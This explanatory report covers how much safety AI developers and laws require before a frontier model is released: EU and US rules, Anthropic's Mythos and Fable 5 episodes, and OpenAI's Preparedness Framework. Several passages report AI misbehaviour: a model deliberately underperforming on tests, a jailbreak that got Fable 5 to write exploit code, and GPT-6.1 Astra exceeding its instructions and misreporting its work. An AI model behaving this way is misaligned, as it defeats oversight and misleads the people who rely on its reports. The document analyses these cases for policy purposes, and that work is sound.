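Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, object to the frameworks more fundamentally. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they review five frameworks as they stood in early 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argue that a developer should estimate the total risk it imposes on society and halt if that risk exceeds the benefit. In their view, the companies instead list the dangers they can foresee, test for those, and write as if the list were complete and the tests reliable.

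They make the point about tests by adding words they think the companies left out. For example, Google DeepMind describes safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", and they insert "we assess to" before "pose". A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better technique or a more determined user might still draw it out, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on the test.

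Anthropic largely agrees. It wrote in 2023 that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do, and under its "cannot rule out" rule, a lack of proof that a model is dangerous does not count as proof that it is safe. The charge of overconfidence is therefore too broad, at least for dangers Anthropic had thought to test for.

It is stronger for the dangers left off the list. Anthropic's 2025 policy left out highly persuasive models because the company didn't understand the problem well enough, but it also required a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues observe that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it is small. Using a different method, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

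The MIRI writers want developers to publish probabilities, including one for dangers nobody has thought of, and they accept that some would be guesses. A developer that put the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe at 0.1% would have little evidence for that figure, which might reassure people more than it should. Publishing the guesses would let critics dispute them, but, like the risk estimates that Koessler and colleagues discuss, they should not settle whether to release a system.

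The writers suspect that companies avoid honest estimates because the results would alarm investors and lawmakers. The incentive is real, but companies that didn't know how to make the estimates would leave the same gaps. The writers also state, without arguing for it there, that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with today's understanding. Someone who believes that will find any framework that permits further development too lax. The omissions the writers identify are worth fixing even if they are wrong about the likelihood of disaster.

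Anthropic has since moved towards one of their demands by requiring its Risk Reports to assess overall risk and weigh it against the benefits, which earlier versions of the policy never did. But it has moved away from the other demand, because if a competitor is close behind, the policy no longer obliges the company to halt even when a report finds that the risk is too high.

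## EU and US law: how much safety is required, and from when

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because no outside body had imposed it, but a developer can't rewrite a law. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is the most extensive AI law so far, and several US states have passed or considered narrower ones. However, the EU has postponed the part of its Act that comes closest to a general release standard, and the state bills that would have banned dangerous releases either failed or had the ban removed before they took effect.

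### The EU's test for high-risk systems

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts some of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One group of these systems affects people's access to jobs, education or essential services, or helps the police. The other is AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. The central test is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, an official online copy of the risk-management rules. It requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

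The article doesn't specify who does the judging. In practice the provider, usually the company that developed the system, judges first, because most providers will certify their own systems. The provider must also reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, and test the system before release against thresholds set beforehand. The provider chooses these thresholds itself, but it can't wait to set them until it has seen the results.

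Earlier drafts of the EU AI Act included both stricter and more lenient requirements than the final text. The Commission's original wording required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible" and did not mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) call this unworkable in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, because a developer can always add one more precaution.

European rules on medical devices had already run into this problem. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers weigh costs, much as Britain's ALARP principle does. After the standards body ruled out economic considerations, the organisations that certify devices complained that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document, so the strict wording encouraged companies to hide the trade-off while still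 making it.

The European Parliament wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and precautions weighed against a system's benefits. The final text drops "reasonably" from that phrase, but it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users information. It is therefore still unclear how much cost matters. If a feasible precaution costs 20 times what it is worth, a provider could refuse it under HSE's rules of thumb, but perhaps not under a literal reading of Article 9. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using ALARP to interpret the Act, which would allow the provider to refuse the precaution.

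### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers frontier models and requires their developers to assess and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. CSET describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

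A developer that follows the Code goes through these steps:

1. It defines measurable tiers for each major risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves or users get round the safeguards.
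4. It proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess, and withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.
5. It gives the AI Office a report that justifies the decision, says what would invalidate the justification, and explains whether outsiders influenced it.

The Code sets a standard for release, but each developer chooses its own risk limit. Suppose two companies each estimate a 2% chance that their model will contribute to a disaster, and one has set its limit at 1% and the other at 5%. Only the first has to hold its model back. The second would have to justify its 5% limit to the AI Office, though it could also avoid giving a number, because the Code accepts ratings such as "moderate".

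*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objected to this kind of arrangement a month before the Code came out. It argues that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", and points out that food and drug manufacturers don't have the final say on the safety of their products. Under the Code, a regulator at least sees the developer's reasoning, but it does not approve the model before release. The developer must submit its report by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it has already sent an interim version with the justification.

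Even so, the Code is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's current policy, which does not commit the company to delaying a release when a careless competitor is equally advanced. The Code's rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk has no such exception. Anthropic could still argue that the risk is acceptable because a competitor's model has already created most of it, but it would have to make that argument to the AI Office.

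The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. No fine or recall appears to have become public by early October, only two months later. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that transparency duties also began on 2 August 2026, such as the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. These duties don't set how safe a system must be before release.

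### Why the technical standards were late

The high-risk duties were supposed to begin on 2 August 2026, and companies expected technical standards to specify how to meet the Act's broad requirements. According to Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), regulators presume that a company following an official standard complies unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Without an official standard, each company has to show for itself that it complies.

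The Commission gave the job to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, records the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2026. The date by which the standards bodies themselves expected to finish also kept changing, according to Brandstätter's *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* (2024) and Euronews (2025).

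| Date of the request or estimate | When the standards would be ready |
| --- | --- |
| May 2023 (Commission's request) | April 2025 |
| August 2024 | End of 2025 |
| April 2025 | Some time in 2026 |
| Spring 2025 (Commission's new request) | August 2026 |
| October 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

According to the presentation, the causes were technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. People from more than 20 countries took part, including businesses, researchers and consumer groups. It also can't have helped that the Commission made its request more than a year before the final Act was published.

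In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the standards bodies would publish it without a formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version. In effect, they gave up some thoroughness for speed, applying a good-enough standard to their own work. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee thought this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

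CEN and CENELEC adopted a quality-management standard on 12 July 2026, and it applies from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The risk-management standard, which matters most for deciding how safe is safe enough, is still a draft. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, is taking comments on it until 11 November, which leaves little time to publish it this year.

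According to DIN, the draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Companies that waited for the standard will learn how to set and document a limit, but they will still have to choose the limit themselves.

### The Omnibus: a later start for high-risk systems

The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of them were due to begin. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how lawmakers separated the change from a larger package and passed it quickly.

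*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, delays the duties for uses such as hiring and policing by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It moves the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The EU argued for waiting because companies lacked the standards and official guidance they needed, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. It argued that going ahead would have raised costs and led countries to interpret the same words differently. When the European Commission proposed the change, it said its consultations had revealed problems that could jeopardise the law's effective application.

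This argument is most persuasive for systems that need an outside assessor's approval. If no assessor is ready, even a safe system can't be approved, and the law delays it needlessly. The argument is less persuasive for the many companies that will assess themselves. They could have started with Article 9 as written, and the Commission could have published interim guidance. In April 2025 the Commission told Euronews that it might consider temporary alternatives if the standards were late. But Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission itself missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for explaining which systems count as high-risk, the second deadline it had missed.

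The main argument against postponement is that people will go without the protection in the meantime. The Omnibus says it does not aim to reduce the level of protection. That may be true of the duties once they begin, but it doesn't help someone rejected by a badly tested hiring system in early 2027. Postponement also penalises companies that prepared on time and gives others a reason to expect another extension.

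The delay will still have effects after December 2027. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can usually keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The later date therefore leaves more systems under the old rules. It may also discourage companies from improving old systems, because a significant change would make the full duties apply.

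Thoroughness in writing the standard partly explains why there is a period with no standard for the AI Act's high-risk duties. The search for consensus took time, but the standards bodies also started from an unfinished law, and governments missed deadlines unrelated to the drafting. Lawmakers then chose to move the date instead of starting with simpler guidance. In the meantime, older laws on product safety, data protection and discrimination still limit what companies can release, but there is no general duty to look for an AI system's particular risks and reduce them before release.

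The Omnibus also created one new release standard, for systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. From 2 December 2026, a provider may not release a system designed to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The EU could apply this test within months because it concerns one recognisable harm, which is much easier to judge than whether a hiring system treats people fairly enough.

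### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set a release standard for frontier models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, be able to shut a model down, and undergo yearly outside audits.

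Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it applied strict rules to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do.

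The point about smaller models is a good reason to extend the bill, but a weaker reason to have no rule for large ones. The point about settings is stronger for everyday errors than for weapons, because a general-purpose model has no fixed setting, and someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a model sold for office work.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which does not ban dangerous releases. Its main requirement, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models, including how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law has been in force since January 2026, and companies that fail to publish a framework or to follow it face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

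A company can therefore face more legal trouble for breaking a strict published promise than for keeping a vague one. By METR's count, in December 2025 nine of twelve published frameworks had conditions for halting a release, and eight had them for halting development. SB 53 could make such conditions enforceable, but it lets developers change them if they publish a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause.

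New York similarly weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with lawmakers. The amended Act drops the ban and largely follows SB 53, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

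Illinois' SB 315 adds audits to this approach. Audits make a precise standard more credible because they could catch a company that skips tests its own framework calls for, which readers of the published framework can't easily do. But if the framework says that the company will act "as appropriate", even a diligent auditor may have little to check against or report, so the audit doesn't make the standard stricter.

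### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

The United States has no federal law that sets a general release standard for frontier models, although the government has intervened over one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation, and the Senate already has a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced AI system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. This would ensure that the government saw evidence of danger before release, but the bill doesn't require systems to pass the tests and sets no limit on how much danger is acceptable. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

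For now, the closest thing the US has to a national policy on release is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures could help a company keep to its own standard, but the Accord isn't legally enforceable, and a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment.

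### "Acceptable", "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk"

Lawmakers have used three main phrases for how safe a system must be. The phrases sound similar but can lead to different decisions about the same model.

| Test | Where it appears | Who applies it | When | What it leaves undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable risk | AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, then regulators | Before release and during use | The level of risk, and whether cost counts |
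| Reasonable care | Negligence law; SB 1047 | The developer, then a court | Usually after harm; SB 1047 required it in advance | What a careful developer does when practice is unsettled |
| Unreasonable risk | SB 1047; RAISE Act as passed | The developer, then state lawyers and a court | Before release | How likely and severe the harm must be, and whether benefits count |

Reasonable care depends on what the developer did. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are negligent if they omit a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. This is close to the rule in the worked example at the start, except that a court usually applies it once everyone knows the harm happened.

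Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the model. A developer could take every sensible precaution and still have a dangerous model, because nobody knows how to make it safe. For example, even a careful company cannot currently reach RAND's highest level of security. Such a company might satisfy a duty of reasonable care, but a ban on unreasonable risk would require it to withhold the model. The ban is therefore stricter than the duty where safety research has fallen furthest behind.

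"Acceptable" and "unreasonable" differ partly in who bears the burden of proof. The Code requires the developer to justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, whereas the original RAISE Act would have required the state to show that the risk was unreasonable. That difference could have been decisive for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic could neither show that the model was dangerous nor rule it out. Without stronger safeguards, Anthropic would have struggled to justify a release under the Code, but New York would also have struggled to prove that the release was illegal.

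Courts can clarify vague terms over time, as they did with "gross disproportion" in British safety law, but only when cases reach them. Common harms will lead to cases, though slowly, as the lawsuits over GPT-4o show.

Waiting for court cases to settle how much safety is required is a poor plan for catastrophes, and the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay for only 1% of it. If lawsuits are the only deterrent, the company has little financial reason to prevent the other 99%.

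## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: limited access, public release and suspension

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, although no American law set a safety standard that the model had to meet before release. By the company's account, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic would give access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

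Anthropic's announcement of this programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

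The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Completing one takes more than finding isolated flaws, but it doesn't prove that the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

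Anthropic said it would release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It gave no figure for how well those safeguards had to work. It planned to try them first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

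Open-source projects were less able to keep up. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of them, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. By May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. People still had to reproduce each flaw, write a report and design a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they had no time to write more patches.

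The table shows progress on open-source flaws of every severity. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post in which Coopersmith (2026) copied them from Anthropic's public dashboard to a security mailing list. The November figures come from a later edition of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
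| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But a fix protects people only once they install it. The figures also include flaws that other Claude models found, not just those Mythos Preview found.

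The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, noticed the same gap in June. He wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, found something "fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing details. Anthropic does have an ordinary reason for secrecy, since security researchers usually keep a flaw private for about 90 days so that attackers can't use it before there is a fix. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the details. But until the details come out, outsiders can't judge how much the unrevealed flaws matter.

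The limited period therefore gave the partners a useful head start but was far too short to repair the world's software. If Anthropic had waited for maintainers to fix every flaw it had reported, it would still have been waiting in November. Some of the repair work didn't require Mythos Preview. In three weeks, companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

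Anthropic also used the time to build better filters. On 22 May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model, and 18 days later it released one. This was a quick change of position, but Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, and the new safeguards may have been nearly finished by 22 May.

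### The lead that Anthropic gave up

In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and by doing so had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" over its rivals, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports the same four-month hold. The "race to the top" is Amodei's idea that a careful developer can push its rivals to become more careful too. In November, Amodei (2026) claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

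Nobody outside Anthropic can check this estimate. "A significant chunk" could mean three weeks or three months, and Amodei had an interest in describing the hold as a sacrifice, especially because the company was about to sell shares to the public. The four months also include the period before the April announcement, when some partners were already using the model. Fable 5 was released to the public nine weeks after the announcement.

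Still, the hold must have cost Anthropic money, because it couldn't sell its best model to most of its customers while competitors were improving theirs. Bau (2026) recalls in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* that OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 felt like theatre because the company had nothing at stake. Anthropic, by contrast, was turning away paying customers. Much of the benefit of waiting went to users of the repaired software who had never paid Anthropic, so the company had a weaker financial reason to wait than society did.

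### Fable 5 and the government's order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used, including classifiers that detect requests for dangerous cybersecurity work.

Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

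Three days after the launch, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control directive, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the US Department of Commerce. The order required Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

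The government cited its national security authorities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The evidence turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, describing a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had used this method to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

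*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls against frontier models. Export controls are an awkward way to protect the public from misuse of a model. They exist to keep technology away from foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the order as written would have let him keep his access. It protected the public from him only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

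Anthropic complied but disagreed. It argued that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The government had acted without such a process, but within three days, although Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had that month described political institutions as wise but very slow.

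### Could older models do the same?

Critics of the order said the bypass had revealed nothing new. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #173* that Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both already on sale, could easily find the same weaknesses.

Anthropic's tests support this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

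The claim about older models is probably correct, because Anthropic reviewed the evidence with both Amazon and the government, either of which could have contradicted its results. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back. In its first statement, on the day of the order, it said that the bypass had revealed minor flaws but did not mention that the model had also written exploit code.

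That doesn't make the government's reaction unreasonable at the time. By Zvi's account, officials phoned Amodei wanting him to act, but he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they felt he wasn't taking the problem seriously enough. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic called better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws, and only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Officials who had just learned of one gap couldn't yet know whether there were bigger ones. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4, when it added safeguards because it could not rule out a danger.

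This reasoning justifies a short suspension better than a long one. Comparing the reported results with those of older models should take days, and the government kept the public version offline for about 18 days.

### The terms of the return

The government first wanted Anthropic to fix the bypass. Zvi thought this impossible, because attack and defence overlap so much in cybersecurity that a filter could separate them only by removing much of the model's ability to program. He was partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but admitted that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

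The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers found both the new safeguards and the old ones that had led to the suspension extraordinarily strong.

The US government began restoring access on 26 June, when it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He used the word "approve" even though the United States has no licensing law for AI models.

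Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a wide release;
- to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research and testing;
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

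Anthropic describes these promises as an extension of its existing cooperation, and it isn't clear which, if any, the government demanded in return for lifting the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The promises do give officials a better chance to object before a launch, when acting on the objection would disrupt far fewer people.

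### Must a safeguard be unbreakable?

A standard that required highly capable models to resist every jailbreak would in practice ban their release. Anthropic suspects that nobody can currently make such a model immune to jailbreaks, and it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

It makes more sense to judge a bypass by what an attacker gains from it. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. A narrow but harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers the bypass that Amazon reported to be minor.

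In June there was no agreed way to test that judgement. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

1. How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools, including weaker models?
2. How many different kinds of attack does the technique help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
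4. How easily can someone learn the technique?

A scale like this would have given Anthropic and the government a more precise basis for their dispute than how concerned Amodei seemed. But as public models improve, the same bypass adds less to what attackers can already do, so its score on the first question falls even though the harm it could cause does not. Anthropic already relies on such comparisons. It defended Fable 5 partly by saying the model's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already in use. Koessler and colleagues warned about this kind of reasoning.

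High block rates can also mislead. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic therefore combines its filters with monitoring, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attacks. A filter that occasionally fails may be good enough if the company notices attackers before they have made many attempts.

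The acceptable number of safeguard failures depends on the harm they could cause. Defenders can still limit the damage after an attacker gets one software flaw from a model, but probably not after someone gets the missing step for a pandemic weapon. Biological safeguards should therefore meet a much stricter standard than safeguards for routine security research, even if neither can be perfect.

### The price of stricter filters

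Fable 5's filters most often wrongly block programmers and security staff, whose legitimate work resembles an attacker's. Anthropic made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch and knew this would frustrate people. Many users complained even before the new classifier made the filters stricter. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

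Anthropic did not say what share of harmless requests Fable 5's filters block, but it did publish figures for an early version of the weapons filters it used on Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that those filters increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Fable 5's filters probably block a larger share of harmless requests, because debugging code is far more common than asking about nerve agents.

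Storing data for 30 days is another drawback, since some businesses don't want an outside company to keep their code or documents. Anthropic says the policy has hurt it with customers. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* argues that the limits on Fable 5 damaged the company financially, which is plausible, though nobody has published a figure.

These drawbacks look acceptable if the alternative was to keep the model from the public. Most people use a chatbot for purposes unrelated to hacking, and they got a much better model, even if it wrongly blocked some of their requests. A small company that wants to check its own code for flaws benefits less, because the filters interfere with the ability it needs.

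### Limited access as a middle course

Since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, other leading developers have also limited access to their models. By the time the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, it had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). OpenAI later limited the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access to it (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026).

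By autumn 2026, the leading American developers commonly limited access to their most capable models, though not to every new model. Anthropic, for example, made Claude Opus 5.5 generally available that September. A company may also restrict a model's initial release because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone at once, rather than for safety. Argon started with limited access, as Mythos Preview did, but Google did not build its release around a programme like Glasswing, in which early users were meant to repair software before others got the model.

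Limited access is most useful when the selected users can use the wait to make the later release safer, as Mozilla did with its 271 fixes. It is less useful if they only get a better product sooner.

Limited access also favours large firms. Of the 11 partners that Anthropic named in April, ten were big companies and the other was the Linux Foundation. It made sense to start with them because billions of people depend on their software, and fixing a flaw in the iPhone protects everyone who uses one. But a hospital or small manufacturer with its own software got no direct help in checking it. Security companies on the list, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, could also use a tool that their smaller competitors couldn't buy. Once the free credits ran out, partners had to pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens, which is harder for a small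 organisation to afford.

Anthropic has widened access since then. The programme has added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work and use its most capable models with fewer filters. This helps smaller teams, but they are applying six months after the largest companies got in. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. Until one does, Anthropic will keep deciding which security teams, including its competitors' teams, get its best tools.

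## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one released with limits, one held back

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, days after giving the model its highest rating for dangerous cyber ability. Later that month, it cancelled the October release of an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model went beyond its instructions and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. The two decisions came less than four weeks apart and concerned closely related models, so comparing them is a good way to see what release standard OpenAI applies in practice.

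### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's policy for catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up the development of better models). The table gives the cybersecurity thresholds and the duties attached to each.

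| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Remove obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Sufficiently reduce the risk before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal | Sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well, even if it has no plans to release the model |

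The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI doesn't specify how unlikely such harm must be. The 2023 version had a stricter written rule, under which OpenAI had to score each model again with its safeguards in place and could release it only if that score was medium or lower.

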